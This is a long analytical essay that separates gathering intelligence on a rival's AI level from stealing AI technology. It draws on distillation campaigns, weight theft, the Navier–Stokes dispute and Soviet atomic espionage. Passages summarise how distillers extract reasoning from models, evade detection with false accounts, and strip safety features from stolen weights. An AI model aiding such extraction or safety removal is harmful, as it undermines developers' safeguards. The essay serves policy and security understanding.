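# Spying to Learn How Advanced a Rival's AI Is, and How It Differs from Stealing the Technology

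## What there is to find out about a rival's AI programme

A government may spy on a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) programme to steal the technology, or only to find out how good it is. Copying an AI model gives the government a working system it can run. If its spies only learn what the model can do, it gets an estimate, which can help it plan better, or make its plans worse if the estimate is wrong.

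In November 2026, China's government had reason to suspect that foreign laboratories held models far better than the ones they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), went online within the hour. Chinese officials could therefore learn that such models existed without using a spy. But neither article describes what the models can do or how far ahead of China's own they are, which an official would most want to know.

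Chinese officials had worried for months about Mythos, an Anthropic model they knew much more about. It was very good at finding flaws in software, and in July only some "trusted" American organisations could use it. Two people familiar with official discussions told Reuters that the authorities feared Washington might deploy it against Chinese interests (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). By August officials were also asking why Anthropic denied China the model for normal purposes, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, noted that this conflicted with Beijing's public case for cheap and open AI.

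American analysts could easily face the same problem as the officials in Beijing. The same Reuters report describes talks between Chinese ministries and companies about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including ones not yet released. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a hypothetical outcome in which a Chinese equivalent of Mythos stays inside laboratories and ministries, and foreigners hear only rumours of it.

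### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To make one, a developer needs compute (the chips and processing power used to train and run models), a very large amount of data, and methods for turning the two into a useful system. Some of these methods are in published papers, while others are algorithmic secrets, which a company keeps to itself because they let it train or run models more effectively than its competitors.

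Training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts pieces of text or other data. After each attempt, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve the next prediction. A large model has trillions of these numbers, called parameters or weights. They are the finished product, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Post-training then improves the model in particular fields and adds safety features. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model works by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests.

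The developer tests the result, and its own staff often use the model before any customer sees it. Release comes last, if at all, and may mean paid access over the internet, access for a few chosen partners, or publication of the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes formal checkpoints for a government-run project before pre-training, after pre-training, before internal use, and before each expansion of the model's permissions. The proposal concerns safety, but the list is also useful to an outside observer, because a laboratory's capabilities may change greatly between any two of those points while its public products stay the same.

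Developers differ in what they disclose, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Part of the process | What outsiders can usually learn | What the developer usually keeps back |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large data centres, announced investments and chip orders | How much goes into any one training run |
| Data | Broad kinds of source | The exact mixture, and data made in-house |
| Methods | Published research | Algorithmic secrets |
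| Trained model | The weights, if the model is open-weight | The weights and often the size of a closed model |
| Testing | Scores published at release | Results for models still in development |
| Internal use | Occasional disclosures and leaks | Which models the staff use, for what, and how well they do |
| Release | Whatever users can test for themselves | How far the product falls short of the best internal model |

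Some developers are more secretive than others about details such as model size. Business Standard (2026) reported that Moonshot and Alibaba, two Chinese developers, have each built models with more than 2 trillion parameters, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their own figures confidential. An American analyst can download and examine a Chinese open-weight model, but a Chinese analyst cannot do the same with Mythos. However, some Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, have closed models as well as open ones.

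American companies sometimes disclose a lot about models that most people cannot use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the first version of Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap" in the model's test scores. In a separate risk report, Anthropic said it was using the model more autonomously than any previous one. A foreign service could learn from these documents that the model was a large advance, and roughly in which fields, without obtaining any code.

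Outsiders can sometimes try a model while its developer is still testing it, but they may misidentify the developer. In 2026 an anonymous "stealth model" called Hunter Alpha appeared on a public platform, and people suspected that it was V4, the next major model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports that it was an early test build from Xiaomi, where a former DeepSeek researcher runs the AI team.

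### The gap between public and internal models

As of December 2026, the leading laboratories hold stronger models than any they have released, so their public products understate how advanced the laboratories are. The best evidence of the unreleased models' abilities is the work they have done. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Mills attributes to unreleased models some of the year's most serious safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Results like these are stronger evidence than anonymous testimony because outsiders can check a proof, but they show only the models' best performance in a few fields.

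Part of the gap is delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and other preparation before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before the public could, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). An analyst could easily account for delay alone by assuming that a rival is a few months ahead of its public model.

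Models that are never released are harder to allow for. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to release. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By Anthropic's account, Model 2 was a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Three months later, Mills's sources described unreleased models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. Although Anthropic publishes more than most companies, outsiders cannot tell whether the gap had widened, the sources had other models in mind, or they simply used stronger words.

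The gap between laboratories' internal and public models will probably last. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear answer on whether laboratories would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One reasoned that a company would withhold its largest model, because it costs too much to serve and competitors could learn from its outputs, and would sell cheaper models derived from it. The sample is small, and interviewees also said that the need for revenue, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting work against secrecy.

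Writers often use "unreleased" and "internal" loosely, but the difference matters for intelligence work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves the term "internally deployed" for models that do privileged work inside the laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems. An unreleased model is any model that the developer uses or tests but has not offered to the public. A newly trained model sitting on a server raises the laboratory's level of capability, while one that hundreds of engineers rely on every day may also help the laboratory build the next model faster.

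This affects how far anyone can trust published comparisons between countries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch compared only released models, so that gap may not be China's true distance from the United States, even though Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. The distance is longer if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, and shorter if a Chinese laboratory is keeping a strong model to itself.

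Even a spy with full access to a laboratory may find no document that settles how advanced its AI is, only test results, opinions and a good deal of disagreement. Anthropic said it was less confident in its risk assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### Four questions, and two kinds of spying

An intelligence service studying a foreign laboratory may ask how capable its systems are now, how fast they are improving, what resources support them, and what the owner intends to do with them. It may answer one of these questions well and another poorly. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September 2026 that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber marked a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*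 that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. Chen was writing about what the models can do. The fear that Washington might use Mythos against China is about intent, which testing the model would not reveal.

People also easily confuse present capability with the speed of improvement, since they tend to express both as a lead in months. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before it answers), the company told senior American officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Five months later DeepSeek caught up. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI called that a "jarring moment", according to The Washington Times (2025). The estimate of the lead had been about right, but OpenAI had not foreseen that the first laboratory to catch up would be Chinese.

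This section covers a rival's present AI capability and how fast it is improving. Resources matter here as evidence of both, and intentions as a reason to care about them. A developer's capability level is what its best AI systems, released or not, can do on a given date.

Capability intelligence is information about how advanced a rival's AI is and how fast it is improving, whether gathered secretly or openly. It changes what its holder believes without adding to what they can build or run.

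Capability theft means taking weights, code, methods or outputs that let the taker build or run a comparable system, which changes who has the capability.

The definition of theft should cover a model's outputs because of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory on industrial-scale distillation of American models since late 2024. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. These findings come from one side in a rivalry, but if they are right, Chinese progress depends partly on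 what American companies choose to sell, and estimates of its speed have to allow for that.

### Who wants to know, and what they would decide

Governments want intelligence on a rival's AI capabilities mainly to set technology policy. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to slow Chinese AI, and it needs some idea of how good Chinese AI is to judge whether the restrictions work. China's government needs to know how its own models compare with foreign ones before it limits foreign access to them, because its companies would lose customers and the limits make sense only if the models are worth protecting.

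Governments are often poorly informed about laboratories on their own soil, too. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems a company has or what those systems can do, because they would already need that information to compel its disclosure. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that foreign hackers could end up knowing more about American internal models than American national security leaders do.

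Armed forces and security services have a more urgent use for this knowledge. If a rival's model can find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, they need to decide which systems to repair first, how soon to repair them, and whether to build a similar tool. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360, has said publicly that China needs its own Mythos. They waste money and effort on defence if they overestimate the rival, but underestimating it leaves power grids and hospitals running software that its model can break into.

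A rival company is usually deciding how fast to move. A laboratory that believes it is well ahead can spend more months on testing, while one that believes it is behind will be tempted to skip them. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic alone made no commitment to pause internally, it would most likely reach human-level AI first. Whether that is true depends on what Anthropic has developed internally, but its competitors can see only the products it sells.

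Partners to a treaty would need to decide whether to sign it and, later, whether to keep to it. Shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) called it an open question whether the United States and China could trust each other to abide by norms on AI security. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AI project set up a division to track adversaries' progress and a separate effort to develop ways of verifying an agreement, possibly with controls embedded in chips. Public releases would be a poor substitute for either, because a treaty that limited what laboratories may train would also apply to internal models, and a country could break it for a long time without releasing anything new.

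## How learning a rival's level differs from taking its technology

Leaked test results don't improve the AI systems of the government that receives them, while a copy of a model's weights gives that government a new system to run. A stolen training method is harder to classify because it is also information, and at first it changes only what the government believes about how to train a model. A useful test is to suppose that the government's researchers, chips and budget stay the same. If the researchers can still build a comparable system sooner with what the spy brought back, the spy has taken some of the rival's capability. If they get there sooner only because an alarmed government gives them more money and chips, the spy has delivered capability intelligence, and the progress comes from the government's own spending. "Theft" here means the transfer of a capability, whether or not anyone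 broke the law, and stealing a test score may well be a crime even though it transfers no capability.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how news of a rival's progress can speed up a laboratory that has learned no new method. Laboratory A finds that one of its systems is dangerous and can publish proof of the danger, without technical instructions or performance figures. Laboratory B sees the warning and decides whether to bring forward its next big investment. B's payoff from doing so is v − c − h, where v is the commercial gain from moving early, c is the cost, and h is the extra accident risk now that B knows the danger is real. The gain v is larger if A has reached a technical milestone. Suppose the payoff is +4 if A has reached the milestone and −4 if it has not. B will then speed up if it thinks A is more likely than not to have reached it. B may have a better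 model sooner as a result, but it still has to develop that model itself.

### Achievements and techniques are separate secrets

A project can hide what it has achieved, how it did so, or both. That gives four combinations:

| | Techniques secret | Techniques known |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement secret | The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, before August 1945 | South Africa's atomic bombs, which used a simple and widely understood design, before the government disclosed them in 1993 |
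| Achievement known | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for which the company published test scores but not the weights or full training methods | Olmo 3, for which the Allen Institute for AI published the weights, data and code |

American officials had hidden even the existence of the atomic bomb project, but the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed everyone that such a bomb was possible. Five days later the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history that explained some of the methods.

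What a spy can still learn depends on what a project has already disclosed. Anthropic had already published Mythos Preview's test scores, so a spy inside the company would have added most by taking the weights or the methods. In South Africa's case, foreign services already knew most of how a nuclear bomb works and mainly had to learn whether the country had one. Competitors can also know who is ahead without spying, as long as they publish their results and have reason to believe each other.

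### What a thief gains from the weights

The most complete way to steal an AI model is to copy its weights. RAND, an American research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, lists several things an attacker might do with stolen weights. It could train away the model's safety features and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development, or sell copies to other governments, some of which might pay more than $100 million. It could also get early use of an unreleased model. If that model made AI research five times as fast, a country that was behind could use it to overtake its rivals. Banerjee doubts that an attacker could make money by selling public access to the model, because the original developer would have more chips and lower costs.

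But the weights would not be enough to build the next model. A thief can learn the model's architecture (how its parts fit together) from them, but little about how the developer trained it. Stolen methods are useless until someone with enough chips applies them, but they can improve every later model. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Banerjee thinks that anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too.

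| | Capability intelligence | Capability theft |
|---|---|---|
| What the spy takes | A test score, a demonstration or an employee's account | A weights file, training code or millions of saved answers |
| How long it is useful | Until the rival's next important model | As long as the taker can use it, though its value falls as other models catch up |
| Passing it to others | Easy to repeat, but hard for the recipient to check | Easy to copy and to check, but the recipient needs chips |
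| What the victim loses | Secrecy about its position, and the chance to surprise or bluff | Sole control of the capability and its safeguards |
| Main defence | Care over what staff, products and publications reveal | Security for weights and code, and limits on bulk use |

Stolen weights do not degrade with age, but they can quickly lose most of their value. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a government that stole a released model would gain only a few months over one that downloaded a free model. An attacker that expects to succeed only once therefore has good reason to find out which model is worth stealing before it attempts a theft, and this may require capability intelligence.

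The defences differ too. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and set out five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Such measures protect the file containing the weights, but they cannot stop an engineer from telling a friend how good the new model is.

A government might steal a model's weights and run them only to measure what the model can do. This would give it better information than any leaked test score, because it could set its own tests and remove the safety features that hide some of the model's abilities. But it would still be theft, since the government could use the model for other purposes at any time. Even a government with only enough chips to run a few copies could pass the file to an ally with more. A spy who ran the same tests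 on the laboratory's own computers and took away only the scores would be gathering capability intelligence.

### Distillation: the same questions can test or copy

An analyst who wants to measure a foreign model's ability sends it problems and grades the answers. A developer who wants to copy the model can send it the same problems and train another model on the answers.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model to train its own. The developer can ask the stronger model to write new training examples, or trick it into revealing the step-by-step reasoning that many American companies hide. It can also use the stronger model to clean errors out of training data, or to mark its own model's work during reinforcement learning. Good marking is valuable because some answers are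 hard to check. A weak model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a program rewritten in another language still has every feature of the original. None of these methods requires the stronger model's weights, so protecting the weights does not prevent them.

A large number of questions is often the best sign of copying. A thorough test might put 1,000 questions to a model ten times each, for 10,000 exchanges. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, more than 1,600 times as many. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these amounted to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the entire dataset of worked examples that DeepSeek's R1 model learned to imitate contained 6.4 billion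 tokens.

CNAS also looks for false identities, similar prompts from many accounts, and sudden switches to new models. During one campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. But an intelligence service would also want to test a new model quickly, and might well use false accounts. Ordinary users make these signs even harder to interpret. China's users cannot openly buy American AI services, and Lawfare reports that students, professors, programmers and hobbyists pay for the same hidden routes that distillers use.

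The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA was the American government's most detailed public case against the six Chinese companies. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. They also argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out its spending on distilled data, as Stan reports. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies accept that developers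 often use distillation legitimately, but object to malicious extraction on an industrial scale.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much capability they gained from distillation. To measure it directly, an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and CNAS puts the cost of such runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not settle the question, because the results have more than one explanation. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles, which might be due to distillation or to companies concentrating on commercially useful skills. CNAS argues that firms in such a competitive market would not put so much effort into something that did not work. But in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that companies relying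 on distillation should have "little confidence" in their models' integrity and reliability, according to Axios.

Distillation becomes theft when a developer trains on the answers, or saves enough of them to do so later. Defences against copying can interfere with measurement. The agencies suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, without telling them. A foreign analyst who tested a model through a suspected account might then underestimate it, and an ordinary customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing why.

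### News that something is possible, and a stolen research plan

News of a rival's success can save a laboratory from dead ends, but only if it includes some clue about the method. Suppose a laboratory has five possible approaches to a problem, each takes six months to try, and only one will work. One team trying them in random order would need 18 months on average to find the one that works. Learning that a rival has solved the problem does not shorten this search, though it may stop the team from giving up after two failures. It may also persuade managers to pay for five teams at once, which would solve the problem in six months at greater expense. But if the laboratory learns which approach worked, a single team can finish in six months.

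The Smyth Report gave Soviet readers information about both the level of the American atomic programme and its technology. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin writes that it showed the scale of the American effort and hinted at some methods that might work and, by omission, some that probably would not. Thousands of Soviet engineers used it as an introduction to the field, and the leaders of the Soviet programme used it as a checklist of problems to solve.

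A stolen research plan would also contain both kinds of information. If it showed how much compute a laboratory expected to use next year and what results it hoped for, a rival would learn how fast the laboratory expected to improve. If it also listed failed experiments, the rival could skip them and save months of work. The plan would also record some of the conclusions good researchers had reached about which ideas are worth pursuing, though spies cannot easily take the judgement behind them, because people learn it mostly by working with more experienced researchers.

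How much the plan helps also depends on who steals it. Suppose the plan is little more than to train a much larger model with familiar methods. A rival without enough chips would learn how far behind it was about to fall but could do little about it, so for that rival the plan would be almost purely capability intelligence. A rival that had plenty of chips but was unsure whether to build so large a model could follow the plan, which would make it valuable technology.

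### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, OpenAI and two outside researchers disagreed about whether the company had acted on news of a result or of a method. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit. Versions A and B of the official problem require a proof that this cannot happen, while C and D require an example in which it does and allow a smooth outside force on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that one of the company's unreleased models had proved C and D.

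By its own account, OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It then set its new model to work on all the open ones, and gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of AI agents. Nearly 100 agents first solved a version, with no outside force, of a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. This persuaded OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the outsiders' work before it was public.

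The outsiders were two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. On 15 August they had shown that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up this approach, known as forcing, after hearing of their unpublished work, and that almost nobody else was using it. Buckmaster had also put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says the company did not answer when asked whether it had trained on them. But he wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

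If OpenAI heard only that outsiders had solved a famous problem, it received capability intelligence that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI says it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and that it learned they had solved the forced Euler problem only after it finished its own proof. The mistaken rumour still led OpenAI to make a very large effort, which succeeded. "We were curious if ours could do it too," wrote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

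If OpenAI also heard that the pair were using forcing, it learned something about their technique. The word alone could have been a useful clue, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the approach. But it would have been less useful to a company that could try every version of the problem at once, as OpenAI says it did. The most serious possibility is that Buckmaster's drafts helped to train the model. OpenAI would then have acquired part of the pair's method, perhaps without any employee knowing.

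The public evidence does not settle which of these happened. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, although Bubeck said its Euler proof used totally different means. The similarity could have an innocent explanation, since the European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that the proof follows a strategy closely related to earlier papers, which OpenAI cites. OpenAI says it thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. Its training records would be better evidence on that point than the proof.

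Even by OpenAI's account, the pair lost something. According to Live Science, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that a mere rumour can now set off an enormous AI effort before the original researchers have finished, and that people may stop sharing promising ideas. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

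### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

Soviet spies learned both how the American bomb project was progressing and how to build the bomb. In 1944 Ted Hall, at 19 the youngest physicist on the project, offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. He later claimed that he had at first intended only to tell the Soviet Union that the Americans were developing a bomb. But notes from the KGB's archives record his view that the Soviet Union should "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction", which suggests a larger aim. That could still have meant reporting only on progress, but Hall also handed over methods for separating uranium.

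Hall and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, were the two most important spies. Soviet agents made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Moscow received designs for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, data on plutonium and physical samples, including 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's triggering mechanism.

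The plutonium bomb's design was especially valuable to the Soviet Union because uranium was in short supply. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another to form a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality ore, and Soviet engineers would have needed a long time to separate enough uranium-235 from what was left. They could make plutonium from this ore, but plutonium does not work in the simple design. It needs implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal until a chain reaction begins.

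Two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the implosion design, which reassured its leaders that the design was not American disinformation. This mattered to the scientists, who had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. They copied the design, and the bomb worked on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. This was capability theft, because the design let the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner with the same engineers and the same poor ore.

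Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated two to three years, while recognising that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without help. His estimate is an expert's judgement, not a detailed calculation. Gordin replied that Soviet scientists checked and rechecked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time at all, though they "surely saved much uncertainty". Holloway is probably closer to right about the time, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. But Gordin's point about uncertainty matters even if the spies saved no time.

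Stalin at first refused to support Kim Il Sung's plan to invade South Korea because he feared that the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he believed the Soviet bomb would deter them, according to the historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev. Suppose, to use invented figures, that without stolen designs the first Soviet test was equally likely to come in 1947, 1949 or 1951. The average date would still be 1949, but there would be a one in three chance that Stalin had no bomb in 1950. By removing the risk of a long delay, the spies may have made the war more likely to begin when it did. Their contribution is hard to separate from other influences, though, such as the communist victory in the Chinese civil war and the departure of American troops from South Korea, both in 1949.

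Soviet spies also reported on the size of the American arsenal, which was a purer form of capability intelligence. In the memoir *Special Tasks* (1994), the former Soviet intelligence chief Pavel Sudoplatov wrote that Fuchs had reported American production of 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and 20 kilograms of plutonium a month. Soviet officials used such figures to estimate the number of American bombs and, by Sudoplatov's account, concluded that the United States was not ready for a nuclear war in the late 1940s. Historians have rejected other claims in the memoir, so this one needs some caution. Production figures were also an imperfect guide to the number of finished weapons. At roughly six kilograms of plutonium a bomb, 20 kilograms a month would have been enough for about 40 bombs a year, but according to declassified American figures, the whole stockpile was only 13 bombs in 1947 and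 50 in 1948.

### A difference of kind or of degree

For finished systems, learning a rival's level differs in kind from taking its technology. A government can collect any number of test scores and still not have a copy of the weights.

When a spy learns about methods, learning a rival's level and taking its technology differ in degree. A single conversation with a rival's engineer can reveal how good a model is, which approach produced it and how to avoid a common mistake. The best measure of how much technology has been transferred is the time it saves a particular recipient that makes no extra effort. A test score alone saves no time, a hint such as "forcing" might save weeks or nothing, and the stolen bomb designs saved two to three years if Holloway is right.

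A country that is behind can gain much more technology from spying than one that is ahead. The Allies had little to copy from the weaker German atomic bomb project, so they spied on it mainly to learn how far it had got. An American spy in a Chinese AI laboratory would likewise bring back mostly capability intelligence if the laboratory was behind, though it might be ahead in some techniques. A Chinese spy in a leading American laboratory could bring back either capability intelligence or technology worth copying.

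The victim often cannot tell what a spy was after or how much the spy took. A laboratory that finds an intruder on its network may have to assume that its model's weights were stolen, even if the intruder wanted only test results. Its government may then respond as it would to a theft and become less willing to cooperate with the country responsible.

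## What evidence reveals an AI programme's level

Outsiders can count some of a rival's chips more easily than they can see its best test results, so analysts often start from the chips and try to estimate how good its models are.

### From chips to strategic effect

Chips running for weeks or months supply training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training compute and good methods produce a model whose abilities may give its owner a military or commercial advantage. An analyst who misjudges any of these steps carries the error into every later one.

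In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write the early steps as equations. If a developer spends i dollars, its compute budget is b = f_h(i), where f_h describes how much computing a dollar buys. The model's performance is p = f_a(b), where f_a describes how well the developer's methods turn compute into performance, so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

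Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which can be measured directly by tests such as how accurately it predicts the next word, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the real world. Because a capability may appear abruptly even as performance rises smoothly, an analyst could predict a rival's performance well and still be surprised when its model becomes able to break into a power grid.

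Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In image recognition, researchers halved the compute needed for a fixed level of accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated a halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer needs only about 35 per cent of the compute it needed a year earlier to match the same performance. An analyst who relied on last year's ratio of compute to performance would therefore overstate a rival's compute needs almost threefold, or by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 across the full range.

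This is a bigger problem for judging how good a laboratory's models are than for ranking laboratories. If all the laboratories adopt the same improvements, the one with the most compute should still be ahead. The ranking can be wrong if one laboratory has algorithmic secrets that the others lack. It can also be wrong if a laboratory distils another company's model, because the copier's compute total doesn't include the other company's chips that trained the original.

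The hardest step is estimating what strategic effect a model's abilities will have. That depends on how many copies the owner can run, what the owner lets them do, and how well the owner's opponents defend themselves. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, security researchers working without models like Mythos could already find many of the flaws that those models were finding. A rival with a similar model might therefore gain less than the model's test scores suggest, unless it could find flaws faster than defenders repaired them.

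### Chips bought and smuggled

Chip purchases set a rough upper limit on how much training a developer can do. For the largest American buyers, analysts can start from the accounts of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that sum among them using analysts' estimates, according to its *Methodology* (2026) for tracking chip ownership. Even with this much disclosure, the estimates can be wrong. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an error in handling Oracle's chips that inflated the estimated total by about 5 per cent, or the computing power of about 1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

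China's chips are harder to count, because the United States restricts sales of the best ones and smugglers hide what they bring in. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and corporate data to map three routes by which restricted chips probably arrive, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The first starts with public allegations of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detected about a quarter of the total, but possibly as little as 10 per cent or as much as 80 per cent. This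 gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute, and the top of the range would be more than half. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, though both rely partly on the same newspaper investigations.

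A few disputed cases account for much of the evidence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit in which Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Those missing chips make up roughly 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's table of diversion cases. But Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none, so its estimate would fall, but not drastically, if Nvidia is right.

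Analysts can check some allegations against other records. A Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity and that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so many of the servers probably went elsewhere. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries' customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap supports the smuggling estimates but doesn't prove them.

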